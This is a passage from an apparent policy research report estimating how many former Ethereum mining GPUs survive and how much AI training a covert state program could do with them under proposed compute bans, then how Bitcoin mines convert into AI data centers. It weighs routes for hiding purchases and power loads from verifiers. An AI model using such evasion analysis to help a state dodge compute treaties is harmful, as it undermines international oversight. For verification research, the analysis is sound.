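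The rush subsided within days and continued to decline through the winter. By 1 March 2023, five and a half months after the Merge, the five main coins still had extra hash rate equal to at least 12% of Ethereum's old total, or 14% with the median ratios. If graphics cards had supplied all of the 12%, about two million would still have been mining. The true number was lower because some of the hash rate came from ASICs that had moved to Ethereum Classic.

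Most miners left because the other coins paid too little. Kiffer and colleagues found that the reward for a given amount of hashing fell by 87.7%. According to Neumueller's figures, revenue on Ethereum Classic fell from almost $0.014 a day per MH/s to between $0.002 and $0.003, so a 60 MH/s card that had earned about 84 cents a day now earned 12 to 18 cents. At the fleet's average efficiency, the card used about 22 cents of electricity a day, even at a cheap industrial price of $0.06 per kilowatt-hour. In the first ten days, all Ethereum Classic miners earned a total of $5.7 million, according to Merritt, Waters and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Network*, while Ethereum had been paying more than $20 million a day.

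A week before the Merge, Harper and Vera calculated that other coins could absorb 139 TH/s, or 16% of Ethereum's hashrate, before the average miner could no longer cover the electricity bill. *20220916 pow round up* (2022), by the mining pool f2pool, estimated 20%. Both estimates were slightly too high.

Some owners kept mining at a loss. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts from people who were betting that prices would rise, who believed in mining on principle, or who heated their homes and workshops with the machines. These posts are anecdotes and don't show how many cards were involved.

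### Resale and rental

Owners who gave up mining mostly had to sell their cards or leave them idle. Many had sold before the Merge, whose approximate date they knew well in advance. Used prices for the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60% between August 2021 and August 2022, according to Harper, who also knew many miners had sold their equipment that summer. He expected prices to fall another 15 to 50% by the end of 2022.

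Neumueller cites evidence that enough cards reached the second-hand market to affect GPU designers' own sales. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* also describes miners flooding the market with used cards after the Merge.

A large share of the cards probably went to gamers. In May 2022 the RTX 3080 and 3070 gained users faster than any other cards in a survey of players on the gaming platform Steam. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3080 and 3070 Fastest Climbers* (2022) notes that the 2016 GTX 1070 was gaining too, and suggests that old cards were coming back into circulation. Gamers were also buying new RTX cards that spring, so the rise of the GTX 1070 is better evidence of resale.

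Other owners rented out their cards through online marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where customers pay to run their own programs, including AI training, on listed machines. Kiffer and colleagues mention that miners did this but don't estimate how many. Rental is the more worrying route for a verifier because a renter can use many cards without buying or moving any of them. However, the marketplace has a record of who rented what.

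### Reuse by mining companies

Large miners with their own buildings could switch to selling computing power themselves. CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner, is by far the most successful example. HIVE and Hut 8 announced similar plans around the time of the Merge, on a much smaller scale.

HIVE had 6.5 TH/s of Ethereum capacity in September 2022, about 0.7% of the network. Its 38,000 newer Nvidia cards were A4000, A5000, A6000 and A40 models, which Nvidia sells for workstations and data centers. HIVE said these cards could do AI work, cloud computing and engineering simulations. Blockworks reports that only some of the A40s were doing this kind of work at the time, in a pilot at one data center, while HIVE tested mining other coins with the rest.

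Hut 8's reuse was smaller still. It had 180 Nvidia GPUs mining ether in a British Columbia data center until the Merge, and planned to offer them to customers for AI, machine learning and visual effects. McDonald estimates that Hut 8 bought 20,000 to 60,000 cards with the $30 million it spent in 2021, so the 180 were a tiny part of what it owned.

Kiffer and colleagues report that both companies also expanded their Bitcoin mining and were making heavy losses. Even if HIVE had moved all 38,000 cards to AI, they would have been about 0.25% of the cards that Ethereum mining had used. Few other owners had cards as good as HIVE's, or the network connections and customers needed for an AI business.

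### What is left by late 2026

Four years after the Merge, the cards miners bought during the boom are four and a half to six years old. The RX 580 dates from 2017, so some of those cards may be nine years old. Miners ran their cards around the clock with the memory above its rated speed, which wears out fans and memory. Many also lowered the power, which puts less strain on the processor.

Nobody has published a count of the surviving cards, so any estimate depends on an assumed rate of loss. If 5 to 10% of cards fail or are scrapped each year, 65 to 80% last four years, which leaves 10 to 13 million of the 16 million that were running at the Merge. Most gaming cards from those years would still work, so it is safe to guess that millions remain even if the loss rate was somewhat higher.

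Some of these cards are still mining. In May 2026 MiningBoard tracked the mining revenue of 141 GPU models. The models whose revenue had risen most that month included Nvidia's Titan V, which earned $1.85 a day, and AMD's Radeon Vega Frontier Edition, which earned $1.33. A card that draws 200 watts uses about 48 cents of electricity a day at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, so either could earn its owner a small profit. But these were the biggest gainers in a good month (the Titan V's revenue had tripled), and the site doesn't report how many cards are mining.

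For a covert program, gathering the cards would be much harder than finding working ones. Most of Ethereum's network consisted of small-scale and individual miners, according to The Block, and resale has spread the cards further. In McDonald's pool data, about three quarters of the hash rate came from machines above 350 MH/s, most likely with about six cards each. At that size, the whole fleet would have been two to three million machines, few of which can still be intact.

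A state would find former mining cards most easily in its own territory. China banned mining in May 2021, and Ethereum's hash rate then fell by 25.5%, from 611 to 455 TH/s, according to Neumueller. In the same month, McDonald found that 40% of the internet look-ups for a set of mining pool servers came from China. Look-ups do not measure hash rate, and some owners took their cards abroad after the ban. Still, if between a quarter and 40% of the cards were in China at that point, the country had three to four million. Perhaps two or three million would still be there and working. If the state obtained one in ten of those, it would have 200,000 to 300,000 cards of many different models.

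Buying graphics cards at the rate miners did would be hard to hide in a country with an open market. Between late 2020 and early 2022, miners bought two million or more cards a quarter, which, together with a chip shortage, roughly doubled prices. A few hundred thousand purchases spread over several years would affect prices much less, and a government could also hide them by buying through schools, internet cafés or state companies that have ordinary reasons to own graphics cards. A verifier who tracked only former mining equipment would miss cards bought elsewhere, such as a used RTX 3080 from a gamer's PC, which is the same product as one from a mine. Miners bought only about a fifth of the desktop cards shipped during the boom, so a program willing to use old consumer cards could also draw on the other four fifths.

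## How much AI training could the former mining cards do?

Unlike Bitcoin ASICs, the graphics cards that Ethereum miners used can train neural networks, often with the same software that runs on AI chips. But each card is slow by current standards and has little memory. How much training a covert program could do with them would depend on how many cards it gathered, how fast each one is, and how much of that speed is lost when thousands work together.

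### One card

The table below gives the makers' peak figures for four cards that miners commonly used and for Nvidia's H100. A TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX cards have general-purpose cores, which can do any calculation, and tensor cores, which do only matrix multiplication but are faster at it. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so the tensor cores matter more on cards that have them. AMD's RX 580 and Nvidia's gaming cards from before 2018 have no tensor cores.

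| Card | FP16 speed, general cores | FP16 speed, tensor cores | Memory | Memory speed | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 580 | 6 TFLOP/s | none | 8 GB | 256 GB/s | 185 W |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti | 16 TFLOP/s | 32 TFLOP/s | 8 GB | 448 GB/s | 200 W |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | 30 TFLOP/s | 60 TFLOP/s | 10 GB | 760 GB/s | 320 W |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 36 TFLOP/s | 71 TFLOP/s | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 350 W |
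| Nvidia H100 | 134 TFLOP/s | 990 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W |

On these figures, about 17 RTX 3080s or 160 RX 580s would match one H100. A single RTX 3080 running at peak speed would need about 530 years to do 10^24 FLOP, and an H100 would need 32.

The old cards do well only in memory speed relative to compute. The RTX 3080 can read about 13 GB/s for every TFLOP/s of tensor-core speed, compared with 3.4 GB/s for the H100. Miners chose cards with fast memory because Ethash rewarded it.

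Memory size is a much tighter limit. Training commonly stores four numbers for each parameter (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), which take 16 bytes in FP32. An 8 GB card is therefore full at 500 million parameters, with no room left for the text being processed. The RTX 3090 is full at 1.5 billion and the H100 at 5 billion. Shorter number formats can raise these limits, but by less than tenfold.

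A common rule sets a model's size at one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) follows this rule, training an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a run of 10^24 FLOP under this rule produces a model with about 91 billion parameters. Its weights, gradients and averages take up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill about 18 H100s or 180 cards with 8 GB each.

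Developers don't have to follow this rule, and they often train smaller models on far more text. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7×10^23 FLOP, and the data structures needed to train it would fit on 16 such cards. The cards' small memory makes a run of 10^24 FLOP awkward but doesn't rule it out.

Software narrows the choice of cards further. Nearly half of the cards were AMD's, according to the HiveOS statistics, and AMD's machine-learning software has officially supported few of its gaming cards from those years and no longer supports the RX 580. Programmers can work around this, but doing so takes time and makes training slower.

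### The rig around the card

Miners mounted their cards in rigs, which are open frames with several cards attached to one cheap computer. *Cryptocurrency Egalitarianism* (2019) lists ready-made Ethereum rigs with four to twelve cards, including one with eight RX 580s that draws 1,100 watts, or about 140 watts per card. Miners could run cards well below their rated power because Ethash left the processor cores mostly idle. Training keeps those cores busy, and eight RX 580s at their rated power would draw nearly 1,500 watts, which may be more than the rig's power supply can deliver.

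The connections inside a rig are a bigger handicap. A graphics card connects to a computer through PCIe lanes, and more lanes carry more data. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives up to 32 GB/s for a 16-lane PCIe 4.0 slot and notes that a processor has only enough lanes for a few GPUs at full speed. Miners got around this limit by giving each card a single lane through an extension cable called a riser. A PCIe 3.0 lane carries about 1 GB/s, while the H100's NVLink carries 900 GB/s. A few gaming cards also have NVLink, but the RTX 3090 is the only one in the RTX 30 series that does.

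The host computer is weak too. A mining host has very little to do, so miners typically bought the cheapest processor that would start the machine and a few gigabytes of memory. During training, the host must load text, save copies of the model and coordinate the exchanges between cards.

The slowdown from the single lane depends on the size of the model. Suppose each card in a six-card rig holds its own copy of a model with 250 million parameters, about the size of the smaller GPT-2 models from 2019. The cards must average their gradients after every step, so each sends and receives a little under 1 GB, which takes about a second on one lane. If each card processes 16,000 tokens per step at a realistic 6 TFLOP/s, the computation takes four seconds, so the rig spends about a fifth of its time on communication. The slowdown is much greater for a model too large for one card, because the cards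 must then exchange intermediate results over the lane at every step.

Ordinary gaming cards are limited to a single lane only by the mining rig, so an owner could move them into better machines. A program with 150,000 cards would need nearly 19,000 eight-card servers and the networking to connect them, and a verifier might notice the purchase.

### Nvidia's mining-only cards

By contrast, the restrictions on Nvidia's CMP cards are in the cards themselves. Nvidia launched the line in February 2021 to supply miners without taking cards from gamers. The cards have no display outputs, and Nvidia also cut their speed in general computing.

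*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, a preprint by independent researcher Xing Kangwei, reports the best public test, which examined the most powerful model, the CMP 170HX. This card uses the same chip design as Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip before the H100, with about two thirds of the cores switched on. Its memory runs at 1,493 GB/s, nearly as fast as the A100's, but holds only 8 GB, compared with the A100's 40 or 80 GB. It connects to the host computer through four lanes of first-generation PCIe, which together carry about 1 GB/s.

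The 170HX has a theoretical speed of 12.6 TFLOP/s in FP32, but as sold it reached 0.39, or one thirty-second of that. The restriction applies to fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. When Xing compiled the test programs to multiply and add separately, the speed rose to about 6.2 TFLOP/s, half the theoretical figure, as expected when each multiply-add takes two steps instead of one.

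The FP16 results matter more for AI. Two benchmark programs came close to the theoretical speed of 50 TFLOP/s, with or without the software change. In PyTorch, the most widely used training software, the card reached only about 6.3 TFLOP/s. Xing could not determine why, but suspects that PyTorch handles FP16 differently from the benchmarks and that the tensor cores are inaccessible. Xing conjectures that specially written code might get closer to 50 TFLOP/s, but no one has demonstrated this on a training job.

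The AI test ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Xing compared the card's speed with an estimate scaled down from the A100's. The card read prompts at 14 to 45% of the estimated speed and wrote text at 39 to 78%, because writing depends mostly on memory speed. Running a finished model is easier than training one, which needs several times the memory and constant traffic between cards. The preprint contains no training test and covers only one card on a small computer.

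If the result is accurate, a card that sold for $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021 is about as fast in PyTorch as an RX 580, and about 160 of these cards would match one H100.

Nvidia also sold four lesser CMP models. Xing estimated sales of all five by dividing Nvidia's CMP revenue, which was $550 million in fiscal 2022, by market prices. Three different assumptions about the split between the models gave totals from about 463,000 to 640,000 cards. These totals are probably too low, because Nvidia received less per card than the market price. They also leave out the mining cards that Nvidia sold from 2017 onward under other names.

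| Model | FP16 speed on paper | Estimated number sold |
|---|---|---|
| CMP 30HX | 10 TFLOP/s | 73,000 to 183,000 |
| CMP 40HX | 15 TFLOP/s | 127,000 to 254,000 |
| CMP 50HX | 22 TFLOP/s | 138,000 to 172,000 |
| CMP 90HX | 22 TFLOP/s | 53,000 to 89,000 |
| CMP 170HX | 51 TFLOP/s | 12,000 to 37,000 |

Multiplying each model's paper speed by its number of cards gives about 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole line under any of the three splits, equivalent to some 10,000 H100s. PyTorch reached an eighth of the paper speed on the 170HX. If it does the same on every model, the total falls to the equivalent of about 1,200 or 1,300 H100s. Nobody has published a comparable test of the other four models, whose restrictions may be lighter or heavier, so the paper speeds are best treated as upper limits. The line made up only a few percent of the fleet.

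### From one card to the fleet

The time a training run takes follows from the number of cards, their peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training:

days = FLOP needed / (cards × speed × utilization × 86,400)

If there were 15 million former mining cards running at 20 TFLOP/s each, their combined peak would be 3×10^20 FLOP/s, equal on paper to about 300,000 H100s. A state that gathered 1% of them would have 150,000 cards with a combined peak of 3×10^18 FLOP/s. At 10% utilization, those cards would do 3×10^17 useful FLOP per second, or about 2.6×10^22 per day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold among the proposed bans, would take 39 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a little over a year, and one of 10^27 about a century.

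An H100 in a well-run data center would achieve about 30% of its peak performance, so a thousand H100s would do the same work as the 150,000 cards.

Each of the three assumptions could be substantially wrong. Fifteen million cards is close to the estimated size of the fleet at the Merge, but only 10 to 13 million probably still work. The assumed speed of 20 TFLOP/s is what an RTX 3070 reaches on its general-purpose cores. The typical card is probably somewhat slower, judging by the fleet's average hash rate, and the many RX 580s are far slower. But the figure excludes the tensor cores, which at least double the speed of the RTX cards. A fleet average anywhere from 10 to 40 TFLOP/s would be defensible. Utilization is the hardest of the three to estimate.

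### How much speed survives slow links

Even at the best sites, chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30% utilization for one of Microsoft's largest data centers. An estimate for a collection of mining cards has to start from roughly that figure and then be lowered to account for the cards' poor connections.

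Ordinary training methods are impractically slow over home internet connections, which typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years. Connections of a few hundred megabits per second are still slow. In *Mixtures of Subspaces*, eight A100s training the 800-million-parameter model on very long texts ran more than 20 times slower at 300 megabits per second than at 100 gigabits per second. A twentyfold slowdown would reduce 30% utilization to about 1.5%.

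Researchers have found several ways to recover most of this, one of which is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the groups average their changes. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, used a version of DiLoCo. According to Epoch AI, the groups of chips training it computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7, so the chips were busy about 84% of the time.

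Newer variants also shorten the wait for the slowest participant. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) let machines average with a partner instead of with everyone, and move part of the exchange into the background while the chips compute. At 100 to 200 megabits per second, they found that chips were busy about 1% of the time under ordinary synchronized training and roughly 45 to 100% under the newer methods. A failed link only weakens the averaging a little, whereas in DiLoCo it may force the whole exchange to start again. That would help a fleet of old cards, because a program with 150,000 of them would lose 20 to 40 a day at a failure rate of 5 to 10% a year.

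Another way is to send less data. In the training run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants sent only the largest changes, in a 2-bit format, which cut traffic by a factor of more than 146. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5×10^23 FLOP, or half the lowest proposed threshold for a ban. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. *SPICE* (2026) finds that sending fewer numbers to more partners gives better results than the reverse when bandwidth is limited. The SPICE method also keeps most of its speed when links slow down temporarily.

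Mining cards are poorly suited to these methods, which mostly assume that each participant can hold a full copy of the model. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successors to the H100. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of memory, as much as 190 cards with 8 GB each. INTELLECT-1's participants contributed groups of H100s, and the chips in each group exchange pieces of the model at every step over very fast links. A single PCIe lane would need well over two minutes to carry Covenant-72B's 144 GB of weights once.

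Work on splitting one model over many small cards is further behind. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews this work and describes it as more advanced than many researchers realize. In one experiment, a billion-parameter model was trained on Nvidia T4s, modest data-center cards with 16 GB each, with a speed loss of only about 20%. In another, volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken a standard server with eight older data-center GPUs more than three months. The largest public run of this kind that the paper mentions produced a 7.5-billion-parameter model. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that compression made training over slow links more than 40 times as fast, but this was for adapting existing models, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch.

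Splitting a model across cards gets easier in one respect as models grow. According to Epoch AI, when a model's layers get wider, the data passing between them grows in proportion to the width, while the computation inside them grows with the square of the width. The cards then spend a larger share of their time computing, although wider layers also take more memory.

Training in separate groups also makes the computation less effective, because the groups' copies of the model diverge and averaging them yields less than continuous cooperation would. Based on published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. It extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times the FLOP of a centralized run for the same result. On the same trend, 150,000 cards in groups of 180 would need nearly four times the FLOP of a centralized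 run.

This penalty makes the model less dangerous than one trained with the same number of operations in a data center, but a ban at 10^24 FLOP still counts every operation, including those that slow links make less productive. A scattered program could therefore break the limit and still produce a model no better than one a data center could train with 3×10^23 FLOP.

For operations performed, the evidence supports a range of about 13 to 30% if the newer methods work as published. That range is 30% multiplied by the share of time the chips are busy. None of the runs used mining rigs, whose single lanes and weak host computers would lower the figure. A reasonable guess is 10% for a competent, well-funded program that rebuilt some of its machines, and 3% for one that left the rigs as they were.

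### Varying the case

The table below shows estimates under different assumptions. The last column gives the number of H100s that would do the same amount of work at 30% utilization.

| Case | Cards | Speed per card | Utilization | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cards in unchanged rigs | 150,000 | 10 TFLOP/s | 3% | 8 months | 7 years | 700 years | 150 |
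| The illustrative case | 150,000 | 20 TFLOP/s | 10% | 39 days | 13 months | 106 years | 1,000 |
| One in ten of the cards likely to be in China | 250,000 | 20 TFLOP/s | 10% | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years | 1,700 |
| Only RTX 3080s, in rebuilt machines | 150,000 | 60 TFLOP/s | 15% | 9 days | 3 months | 23 years | 4,500 |
| Every surviving card in the world | 12 million | 20 TFLOP/s | 10% | 12 hours | 5 days | 16 months | 80,000 |

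A program could break a 10^24 FLOP ban in every row of the table. Whether it could reach 10^25 depends on the quality of the cards and machines, and it could not complete a 10^27 run unless it owned most of the fleet. Better training methods could shorten all these times by a factor of two or three. Better utilization could shorten the illustrative case by at most a factor of ten, since utilization can't exceed 100%.

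The type of card matters as much as the number. The smallest model among HIVE's 38,000 professional cards, the A4000, has 16 GB of memory and does about 19 TFLOP/s on its general-purpose cores. At that speed and 20% utilization, which is plausible for cards already sitting in a few large buildings, all 38,000 working in one program would have done 10^24 FLOP in about 80 days. That is half the output of the illustrative case from a quarter of the cards. Former mining companies with this kind of hardware deserve a verifier's attention before the scattered owners of gaming cards do.

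The one precedent for gathering this much consumer hardware is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins on people's home computers. It peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI, which is close to the rated speed of 150,000 mining cards. Running at that speed for 100 days would yield 2×10^25 FLOP. But Folding@home recruited its volunteers publicly, and its work divides into independent pieces that don't need fast links between computers.

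The largest training runs conducted over the internet have also grown quickly, by about 20 times a year since 2020. At the end of 2025 they were still about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's, and Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. It considered the shortage of computing power a bigger obstacle than the network connections. A covert program that relied on mining cards would face the same shortage, and could not publicly recruit people to contribute hardware.

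### Electricity

A typical card from the fleet draws about 200 watts when training. With another 50 watts per card for the host, power supply losses and cooling, 150,000 cards would draw about 38 MW. Over 39 days they would use about 35 million kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $2 million at a cheap industrial price of $0.06 per kilowatt-hour. Cards draw less power while waiting for data, so the true figure could be perhaps half that.

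The thousand H100s that could do the same work would need about 1 MW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* suggests that a whole site typically draws twice its chips' rated power, which would raise this to 1.4 MW. The old cards therefore use roughly 15 to 40 times as much electricity for the same training. At a single site, they would draw almost four times the 10 MW above which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most facilities, while the H100s would draw far less than 10 MW. Spreading the cards over many small sites would make each load less conspicuous, but machines at different sites would have to communicate over the slowest links.

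Electricity use alone would rule out larger runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP at the efficiency of the illustrative case would use about 35 million megawatt-hours, 1.5 times what the whole Ethereum network used in the year before the Merge.

The cards may not be cheaper than H100s either. At the 2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million, so 150,000 cards would have to cost less than about $210 each to be cheaper. The average card price was around $450 in 2022. Older models probably sell for less than $210 now, but the buyer would also need staff to collect, test and repair them. The main reason to choose the cards would be that nobody keeps count of them.

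### Against the world's AI chips

Databases that track AI computing leave out former mining cards. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so the mining cards would add to its totals. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The illustrative fleet of 15 million mining cards would add 1.5% to the computing power of the chips sold, and the roughly 12 million cards that probably survive would add 1.2%. Both percentages use rated speeds, which overstate the mining cards' contribution.

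In mid-2025, the fleet would still have matched the world's largest AI data center, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has since reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents on about 1.1 GW of power. The mining fleet would need more than three times as much power to run at less than half that speed.

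Quarterly AI chip sales have grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, Broadcom alone ships the equivalent of the entire mining fleet in two weeks.

The comparison is similar for China. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022 has gone there, including China's own chips. That implies at least 2 million H100-equivalents. The two or three million mining cards that may still work in the country would add 40,000 to 60,000 on paper, or 2 to 3%.

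Mining cards would matter more if verifiers had found nearly all the AI chips, but that is a long way off. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million AI chips would remain unaccounted for. On paper, those chips would have several times the combined speed of every card that Ethereum mining left behind. A state that got even a thousand of them would have the equivalent of 150,000 mining cards in about 125 eight-chip servers.

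## What must change before a Bitcoin mine can house an AI cluster?

A covert program that obtained AI chips would still need somewhere to run them. A thousand H100s need about 1.4 MW, and finishing a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take roughly 150 MW at realistic utilization. Bitcoin mines come in both sizes. They can also remove the heat, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat whether they are hashing or training. But AI chips are packed much closer together than mining machines, and commercial customers expect them to run without interruption, so most of the site between the substation and the chips has to change.

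A mine spreads its load over thousands of separate machines on shelves, each drawing 3.5 to 5.5 kW. An AI cluster puts its chips in racks, cabinets about 60 centimeters wide and a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's current rack-scale systems draw 130 kW or more per rack, according to *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025), an article for the data center certifier Uptime Institute. These systems put 72 GPUs in one rack because the copper cables that link them work only over a meter or two.

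### From the grid inward

| Part of the site | Typical mine | Commercial AI data center | What a conversion involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and substation | One or two lines, few transformers | Two feeds, spare transformers | Reuse, often with a second feed |
| Wiring inside the building | About 15 amps per machine | About 180 amps per 130 kW rack | Replace |
| Building | Shed, container or open air | Clean, sealed hall | Reuse a solid hall, replace the rest |
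| Cooling | Fans blowing outside air | Air up to 20–30 kW per rack, liquid above that | Upgrade for air, replace for liquid |
| Outside network line | Under 0.1 gigabits per second | Hundreds of gigabits per second on separate routes | Replace |
| Backup power | Usually none | Generators for 1.2 to 2 times the computing load, plus batteries | Add |
| Staff | Technicians who swap parts | Network, cooling and software engineers | Hire |

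The substation steps down power from a high-voltage line, and smaller transformers beside the buildings reduce it to a few hundred volts. GPU servers and mining machines accept similar voltages, so all of this equipment can stay. Ramboll, an engineering consultancy, says Bitcoin sites are attractive for their power capacity but need more redundancy in power and cooling. Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* explains that mines often rely on one or two transmission lines and a few transformers because an outage costs a miner only some revenue. An operator with commercial tenants usually wants a second feed. Applied Digital, a mining company in North Dakota, gave its first AI building two feeds.

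AI training also strains a mine's electrical equipment in a new way, because the chips work in step and the power draw of a whole hall can jump and drop many times a minute. ASHRAE, the engineering society that writes cooling standards, lists this "synchronous power behavior" among the things that designers of older data centers did not plan for. A mine's load is almost flat, so its transformers have never been exposed to such swings. Batteries or capacitors near the racks can smooth the swings.

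Inside the building, the total current stays about the same, but the wiring must deliver it to far fewer places. A mining machine that draws 3.5 kW at 240 volts needs a circuit of about 15 amps, while a 130 kW rack on a three-phase 415-volt supply needs one of about 180 amps. The main breakers can often stay, but the panels, cables and sockets downstream of them must be replaced.

Buildings vary more than any other part of a mine. Many mines have no standard racks, and Smolaks notes that some machines stand outdoors with little more than a rain cover. Containers have no room for large racks, their cooling pipes and the people who service them. A shed with a concrete floor is a better start. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and puts more than two tonnes on each square meter, which is too much for many raised floors in older data centers but not for a slab on the ground. The hall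 must also keep out dust and damp, which shorten the life of GPU servers.

### Cooling

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kW per rack. A cubic meter of air that warms by 15°C carries away about 18 kilojoules, so a 25 kW rack needs 1.4 cubic meters of air per second. A 130 kW rack would need more than seven, moving through the front of the rack at about 20 km/h. For the same temperature rise, water absorbs some 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air, so about two liters per second would cool the 130 kW rack. The densest racks therefore have pipes that carry liquid to metal plates on the chips.

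A Bitcoin mine's fans usually blow large volumes of outdoor air straight through the machines. Mining machines tolerate intake temperatures of 40°C or more, but servers with eight H100s are limited to about 30°C. The same hall could therefore cool GPUs with outdoor air for most of the year in northern Canada but would need chillers or evaporative coolers in Texas.

Some newer mines use water-cooled machines, such as the Antminer S23 Hyd, so they already have pumps, pipes and outdoor coolers. An AI operator could probably keep the outdoor coolers. But the cold plates on GPUs have finer channels and need cleaner coolant and closer control, so the operator would have to install new equipment between the outdoor coolers and the chips.

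### The network and the staff

A mine's internet line carries little except block headers and winning nonces. Commercial AI customers want far more capacity, because they serve users and move data between sites. Training at a single site needs little. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text, which would take less than six days to download at one gigabit per second. The finished model is much smaller than its training data.

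The network inside the hall is much harder to build. Each H100 typically has its own 400-gigabit link to the chips in other servers, which is 4,000 times the speed of a mining machine's network port, so a mine's cables and switches are useless for this. IBM ordered tens of thousands of cables for one of its own training clusters, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

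Running a mine mostly means switching machines on and off and replacing power supplies and fans, according to ZeusBTC's *7 key conditions for turning mining farms into ai data centers*, a blog post from a mining-hardware vendor. An AI site needs engineers who can find a bad cable or chip that is slowing thousands of others. Smolaks reports that mining companies have turned to engineers and builders with experience of very large data centers. ASHRAE warns that retrofits for AI often fail for operational rather than technical reasons, because crews have to work around equipment that must stay on. An owner who can shut the mine down first avoids much of this problem.

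### Why the grid connection is the valuable part

A ZeusBTC blog post estimates that a mine in the United States costs about $300,000 per MW to build and an AI data center $8 million or more. Everhem's blog post *The Dangerous Myth of the Bitcoin to AI Data Center Pivot* gives $150,000 to $300,000 per MW for a mine and $8 million to more than $15 million for an AI data center. Neither is an engineering estimate, but the gap is so large that rough figures are enough.

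The chips cost even more. IREN, a mining company that now rents out GPUs, is equipping halls with 200 MW of computing load for Microsoft. In February, IREN (2026) said that $3.6 billion in loans and a $1.9 billion prepayment would cover 95% of the spending on GPUs, which implies a total of about $5.8 billion, or $29 million per MW. The money originally spent on a mine is therefore around 1% of the cost of a finished AI cluster with the same power.

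Converting a mine mainly saves time, because the mine already has its transformers and power contract. Wu put the wait for a new grid connection at three to five years. The grid studies for IREN's planned 1.6 GW campus in Oklahoma were complete in February 2026, but power will start to arrive only in 2028. Smolaks expects large AI campuses to strain the supply of transformers, generators and battery systems, which could also cause delays.

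Companies pay for that time because AI earns much more from each megawatt. Based on the calculator figures for the S23 Hyd, a megawatt of mining brings in about $1.1 million a year before electricity costs. IREN reported in August that its recent AI contracts bring in more than $20 million per megawatt of computing load and pay back their cost in about two years. That payback period makes sense only if the $20 million is an annual figure.

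A mine's existing grid connection is worth less to a government than to a company. Part of the wait for a new connection is a queue, and a state that controls its utilities can move a favored site to the front, although it still has to obtain transformers and build lines. An existing connection would save years only for a program that needed tens or hundreds of megawatts. A thousand H100s, enough to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, need no more power than a medium-sized factory, and many ordinary buildings could supply it.

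### How long a conversion takes and how much load it leaves

An AI cluster can't use a mine's full grid connection for computing, because AI chips need more cooling than miners do and operators hold some power back for the hottest days. In November 2025, IREN said that 140,000 GPUs would need about 460 MW. Its existing sites in British Columbia account for 160 MW of that, which leaves about 300 MW for the four Microsoft halls. Those halls have a combined computing load of 200 MW, about two thirds of their power.

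In British Columbia, IREN estimated that the 160 MW could support more than 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At roughly 1.8 kW per chip, including its share of the rack, they would use about 108 MW, again about two thirds of the total. By the same ratio, a 100 MW mine could support around 37,000 GB300s.

Build times depend on how much of the old site the operator keeps. The Canadian miner HIVE planned to convert its site in Boden, Sweden, and expected revenue about nine months after construction began. Value the Markets' *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* compares this with up to three years for a typical data center. The nine-month figure is a company forecast reported by an investment site, and such forecasts tend to slip. IREN's projects are better evidence because the company has reported on them every quarter.

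### IREN's conversion

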